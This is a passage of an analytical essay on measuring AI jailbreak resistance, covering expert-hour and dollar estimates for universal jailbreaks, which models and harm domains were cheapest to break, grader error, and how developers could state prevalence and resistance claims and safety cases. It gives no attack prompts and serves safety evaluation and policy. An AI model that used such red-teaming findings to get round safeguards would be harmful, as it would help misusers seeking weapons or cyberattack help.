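Littlewood and colleagues suggested answering some of these questions by letting "tame" attackers target a system and recording what they did. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot experiment of this kind.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures effort by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that, on the same model, the Institute's team needed about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

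The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out later that month, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so these times are weak evidence of how long an attack on a current model would take.

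Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attacker's skill, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert. The two times in the report also measure different work. The tester found and applied an attack that was already public on the first model, but the team had to invent one for the second. The 40-fold difference is real, but it would shrink if someone published the second attack.

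### Prices in dollars

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of four companies' flagship models. The study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), tested the models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. They then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

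Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried the domain's full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

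The simplest estimate of cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which comes to \$58 for Grok and \$278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on $K_1 = 8$ requests and continues to $K = 103$ only if it looks promising:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\bigl[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r$$

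Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a request, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the first test, $n$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The factor $r$ raises the estimate when the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea. Suppose a request costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, and 5% pass both. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 requests per candidate and 350 per success, so each success costs \$17.50 if $r$ is 1.

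The table shows these estimates by domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical | \$102 | \$307 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |
| Biological | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | \$136 | \$393 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |
| Explosives | \$164 | \$316 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |
| Cyber | \$206 | \$581 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |

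*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives lower figures and overstates one of them. It describes \$58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested, but the search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. It also gives a price of \$24 for Grok in cyber, its weakest domain by this measure. That figure appears to be a simple average, since the table puts cyber at \$206, the highest of Grok's four finite prices, so the method of calculation can change which domain looks weakest. The ranking of the models is more reliable. When Timm and colleagues varied their settings, Grok's median price across domains ranged from \$120 to \$925, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

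A refusal benchmark would have missed much of this difference. Timm and colleagues also sent each model 360 plainly worded harmful requests, ten times each. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help on one of the 360, so both would have scored 99.7%. Yet a universal jailbreak cost less than \$600 on Gemini in four domains, and none was found for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark would still have ranked Grok last, since it gave harmful help on 15 requests.

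These prices apply to models available in July 2026. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse on Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt at chemical misuse had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts on Neon and 71 on Astra. But some requests are probably much harder than others, so we can't convert these percentages directly into prices.

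### Strong in one domain, weak in another

Companies often build safeguards for particular subjects. Google's systems blocked nearly all of the plain biology requests before Gemini wrote anything, but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Grok's systems similarly blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and none in the other two domains. This fits the attack prices, since biology was the only domain where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

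Filters don't fully explain attack costs, though. Grok's systems blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest of its domains in the table to attack. OpenAI's systems blocked hardly any, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry. A filter that catches plain requests may miss disguised ones, and a well-trained model can refuse without a filter.

Some subjects are also easier to defend. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a company can more strictly block subjects that have few legitimate uses. A strict filter on cybersecurity would hinder many programmers, while one on dangerous pathogens would hinder far fewer people. Companies also choose which domains to work on, and an update may strengthen the defenses in only one. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in every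 other domain about as many worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

The grader may make the biology results look better than they should. In a human-labelled sample, it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. Some universal jailbreaks in biology could therefore have gone uncounted, although the ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that passing was possible, and very clear successes are presumably easier to recognise.

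A single attack cost for a model can therefore be misleading. Strong defenses in biology don't stop someone who wants help breaking into a computer, and someone who mainly wants to hurt people might switch from biology to explosives. Attackers can also switch models, so the capable model that costs least to attack may matter more than the average one.

### What a failed campaign shows

The \$14,200 limit comes from the zero-failure rule. Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks, they put the rule's upper limit of three into the formula. The limit is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results for Grok and Gemini, so it gives no basis for ranking them. It mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did.

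Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least \$14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong, because the formula estimates an average cost and some attackers would spend less. If the average cost of a random search were \$14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first \$1,500.

Many jailbreaks could also exist even though 1,000 random combinations turned up none. By the zero-failure rule, up to about 0.3% of combinations could be universal, or 300,000 in a space of 100 million. They would be hard to find by random search but might be much easier to find for someone who knew where to look. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the red-teamer's.

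The same reasoning applies to time. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour, so that the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-t/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average time to a breach. Ruling out values of $\mu$ that would make 74 clean hours less than 5% likely gives

$$\mu \ge \frac{74}{\ln 20} \approx 25 \text{ hours}$$

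So 74 hours without success support an average of at least 25 hours per successful attack for similar testers using similar methods. The next 74 hours would probably be less productive if the testers had tried their best ideas first, but could be more productive if they were still learning about the model. A different team might also start with an idea that Trajectory Labs never had.

FAR.AI's limit also applies only to static attacks. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models but cost more to run. A month before FAR.AI's tests, Franco (2026) concluded in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* that both models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." The findings are compatible because an attack can succeed on individual requests without producing one technique that works on most requests.

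The date of a test also matters. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The security company F5 reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the version with the new classifier. Even an earlier test might have missed the jailbreak, since Anthropic considered it narrow and FAR.AI was looking for universal ones.

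A price for universal jailbreaks doesn't capture the risk from a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something dangerous. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks…* (Ferreira, 2026).

### When an attack becomes public

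The first person to find a jailbreak puts in most of the effort. If an expert takes seven hours to develop one and shares it with 100 people, the development time comes to about four minutes per user. Anyone who gets the finished attack may need only minutes and very little skill to use it. Measuring the effort needed to discover an attack can therefore greatly overstate how much protection remains after it is published.

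Automation lowers the cost in a similar way. FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its toolkit, so its prices leave out the work of building it. Once someone has built such a toolkit, they can run it on each new model for little more than the price of the requests. The estimates also depend on API fees, so a company that doubled its fees would double its model's price on the leaderboard without making the model safer.

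Developers can make an attack harder again by fixing the weakness it exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Developers of open-weight models can't change copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that people with little skill can reuse a shared attack indefinitely.

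### The cost of getting caught

FAR.AI's estimates include the price of requests but not the cost of replacing banned accounts. On Grok, about one random combination in 16 was universal, and each combination was tested on 40 harmful requests in the first round, so that round alone took about 635 requests per universal combination. If a company banned an account after 100 such requests, and each new account cost the attacker \$20 in fees and trouble, the bans would add about \$130 to the \$58 price. Stricter identity checks could add much more.

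Littlewood and colleagues treated the consequences of detection as a negative reward for the attacker. Someone planning a terrorist attack may care far more about a visit from the police than about \$130. Testers who work with a company's permission don't face that risk and may not face bans either. Their results can therefore understate how well a product deters attackers, particularly those who need many attempts.

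Bans are less useful against someone who already has a working jailbreak. An attacker can also practise on another company's model or an open-weight model, where the target's developer can't see the attempts. Some of FAR.AI's building blocks helped in every domain on both Grok and Gemini, so at least some of what an attacker learns on one model can carry over to another.

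## How safety claims should be stated

A developer that publishes only a refusal rate leaves readers to guess how the model would do under attack. Two separate claims would be clearer. A prevalence claim covers how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use, and a resistance claim covers what happened when capable people tried to get such answers. The developer shouldn't offer the prevalence claim as evidence for the resistance claim without an argument that connects them.

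Zhao makes nearly the same distinction between reliability, which concerns failures in use under stated conditions, and security, which concerns threats that include deliberate attackers. Zhao wants reliability claims to state the version, users, conditions and uncertainty, and treats them as a complement to a security argument, not a replacement.

Inferring worst-case safety from refusal rates on natural traffic requires evidence that models with better rates also take more effort to break, or that a model's refusals don't depend on wording. The comparisons published so far are far from showing either.

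### What each claim must state

| Claim | Field | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Population | Whose conversations, in which product, and what the rate is a share of |
| Prevalence | Sampling dates | When the conversations took place, and which model version answered |
| Prevalence | Exclusions | Users, products and kinds of request missing from the sample |
| Prevalence | Grader error | How often the grader misses harmful answers and flags harmless ones |
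| Prevalence | Interval | The range of rates compatible with the sample |
| Prevalence | Later check | When the developer will compare the figure with real traffic |
| Resistance | Harm domain | The subject, and what counts as a successful attack |
| Resistance | Attacker | Skill, access and knowledge of the safeguards |
| Resistance | Budget | Hours, attempts and money |
| Resistance | Safeguards | Which were on, and how the test handled account bans |
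| Resistance | Successes | Every attack that worked, including narrow ones |
| Resistance | Expiry | The date or events that end the claim |

The safeguards need their own field because one model can have several sets of them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model. GovAI also recommends reporting false-positive rates on benign prompts. These rates should appear beside both claims because over-refusal can improve either one.

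Narrow attacks belong in the list because they can matter a lot. A jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and a report that listed only universal jailbreaks would have left that jailbreak out.

### Rewriting "the model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests"

Suppose a safety claim rests on a test in which the model declined 995 of 1,000 harmful requests. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the developer chose the prompts by hand, that interval applies only to that prompt set. It applies to harmful requests in traffic only if the developer drew the 1,000 at random from traffic. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

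When the failure rate is this low, grading errors could easily outnumber real failures. Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's automated grader against 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people judged not to be successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a grader would flag about 23 of 1,000 acceptable answers, so people would have to read the flagged answers before the developer could report five failures. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the grader misses a quarter of harmful answers, five confirmed failures imply nearly seven real ones.

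With these corrections and some invented details, the prevalence claim might read:

> We replayed 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from August 2026 conversations in our consumer app, and Version 3 declined 995. Our grader misses about a quarter of harmful answers, so we estimate a refusal rate of 99.3% (95% interval 98.4% to 99.8%). About 500 in every million conversations contain a harmful request, so we forecast about three harmful answers per million conversations (one to eight). The sample leaves out API traffic, business accounts, users who opted out of data sharing, and harmful requests that our classifier didn't recognise. We will check the forecast against real traffic and publish the result by 31 January 2027.

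The unrecognised requests are an important exclusion, because they include the well-disguised ones.

The original sentence contains nothing about resistance, so the developer would need a different test to support the second claim:

> In October 2026, four outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get version 3 in our consumer app to help with biological weapons. They had broken similar products before, had no training in biology, and knew which safeguards we use. All safeguards were on, except that a ban added eight hours to a tester's recorded time instead of ending the test. The testers found no universal jailbreak, which we define as a single technique that works on at least 75% of our 72 test requests. They found two narrower attacks, which worked on six and nine of the requests. This claim expires when we replace the model or loosen a safeguard, when anyone shows us a universal jailbreak,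 or on 31 January 2027, whichever comes first.

If testers spend 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the zero-failure bound supports the claim that similar testers would need at least 67 hours on average to find one. The developer can keep this claim after tightening a safeguard, because having to withdraw it after every repair would discourage repairs. The developer should still retest after a large change.

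### Safety cases

A resistance claim reports the result of a test. Deciding whether that result is good enough to release a model takes a longer argument, which engineers call a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this definition to AI misuse. If a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, the developer can base the safety case on that alone. Otherwise, the developer has to base it on the safeguards.

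Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below the threshold.
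- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than \$30,000.

Most of the evidence comes from a red team that tries to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long they spend evading safeguards to do it. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and give them at least the resources a novice would have. Members shouldn't own shares in the company, since that could weaken their incentive to find problems. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer adds time for each one, based on how long a separate team needs to get a new account past the identity checks.

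The developer then estimates whether the delay is long enough to put attackers off. Expected harm per year is

$$H = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ is the distribution of time that attackers will invest, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The harm the assistant adds is the difference between $H$ with the assistant and $H$ without it. Safeguards change only the time. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and needs an extra $E(r)$ days to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

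$$p_{\text{post}}\bigl(r/Q + E(r)\bigr) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and makes one request every two days, so the project takes 60 days without safeguards. If each answer also takes two days of jailbreaking, the project takes 120 days. Suppose also that 20 people try each year, that half of them would persist for 60 days but only a tenth for 120, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. The safeguards then cut successes from one a year to one every five years. A public universal jailbreak would undo nearly all of that reduction.

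For this reason, the hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after safeguards suddenly failed, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

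The case's weakness is that much of it depends on expert judgement, including whether the harmful requests are representative and whether the estimates are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But the calculation requires the developer to state how much delay it needs, and no part of the outline relies on a refusal rate from user traffic.

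### How much the evidence should change a belief

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have experience with aircraft and other critical systems, think people often apply safety cases with too little scepticism. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they distinguish a measured claim from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and want a stated theory connecting the two. "The model declined 995 of 1,000 requests" is a measured claim, and no accepted theory leads from it to the useful claim that attackers won't get help with a weapon.

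They also ask how much evidence adds to prior belief, and whether it also supports the opposite claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a universal jailbreak that would take the four testers 67 hours to find on average. A refusal rate of 99.5% is about as likely either way. If the chance of seeing that rate is 50% without the jailbreak and 40% with it, seeing it raises the belief that there is no such jailbreak from 50% to only 56%. If the jailbreak exists, the 200-hour test would miss it about 5% of the time, so finding nothing would raise that belief from 50% to 95%.

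Bloomfield and Rushby would probably still find the resistance claim weak. They want assessors to judge separately how safe a system is and how confident they can be, and they think red-teaming and random testing of learned models deliver "very low confidence". They recommend adding a separate guard, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, that checks the system while it runs. This works when checking an answer is easier than producing it. It is hard to see what such a guard would look like for open-ended conversation, so developers may have to rely on attack tests for some time.

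The claim should also cover the whole product. US aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, because the hazards of software depend on where it runs. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore argues for assuring the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their attack costs, requires much less than a safety case. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of common jailbreak techniques can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

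The evidence consists of attack results. An attack on a request counts as successful only if the answer complies, addresses the attacker's goal, and contains enough of the harmful content on a prepared list. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, though they cite work suggesting that jailbreaking no longer makes strong models much less capable.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails is vulnerable to techniques that other companies already block, while one that passes has withstood only static attacks. The cut-off for a universal jailbreak also favors developers, since a technique that worked on 70% of requests about explosives wouldn't count. People can also disagree about who has met the standard, because its terms "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" are open to interpretation.

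I would not treat a pass as a resistance claim, but it could be the cheapest useful part of one.

### Official guidance

Much of the recent official guidance on reporting concerns benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary guidance. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid overgeneralising. An unqualified "99.5% of harmful requests" would already fail this standard. One public response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), objects that the draft doesn't specify what should trigger a new evaluation, which is information that belongs in the expiry field.

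In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't cover refusal testing, red-teaming or the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with a resistance claim.

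The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and justify the conclusion. The Institute accepts tests on fixed prompt sets as one kind of evidence alongside red-teaming, and wants outside parties to gather or review some of the evidence. The principles don't set a pass mark, so two developers could follow them and accept very different levels of risk.

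The European Union's Code of Practice has a safety chapter for the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must try to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected use. This requirement is close to the attacker field, but it concerns measuring what a model can do, so a developer could satisfy it without reporting how long its safeguards held.

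### Objections

No model would pass an absolute worst-case standard, so the resistance claim covers only attacks within a budget. Nuclear engineers handle a similar problem by designing for a worst credible event, such as the largest credible tsunami. A developer could choose a weak attacker, so it should publish the attacker's profile and the reasons for it before testing begins.

Attack results also depend on who does the testing, and a clean result from a weak team can look just like one from a strong team. One remedy is to have the same team attack a product with known weaknesses. FAR.AI's toolkit broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it probably didn't fail against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it was faulty. Skill may also affect how many attacks succeed more than it affects which models and domains are most vulnerable. FAR.AI's expert found many more universal jailbreaks than random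 search did, but the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. This gives some support to comparisons between models, but both methods used the same building blocks, and an expert with a new idea might have found a different pattern.

A detailed report could help attackers, but the fields in a resistance claim don't require the wording of any attack, and readers learn little about how to break a model from knowing that four people spent 200 hours on it. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and sent the full version to the companies first. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request it. Some risk remains because attackers could use a list of weak domains to choose which product to try. A developer could reasonably delay publishing the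 list until it has fixed the weaknesses, provided it doesn't publish a reassuring claim in the meantime.

For harms that arise in ordinary use, such as harassment or bad replies to people in distress, the average is the right measure, and a developer should report prevalence first. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against attending only to worst cases, since minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. For biological weapons, the developer should report resistance to attack first. Fraud probably needs both measures, since ordinary scammers do much of the damage and a jailbreak that works for one of them can spread to thousands.
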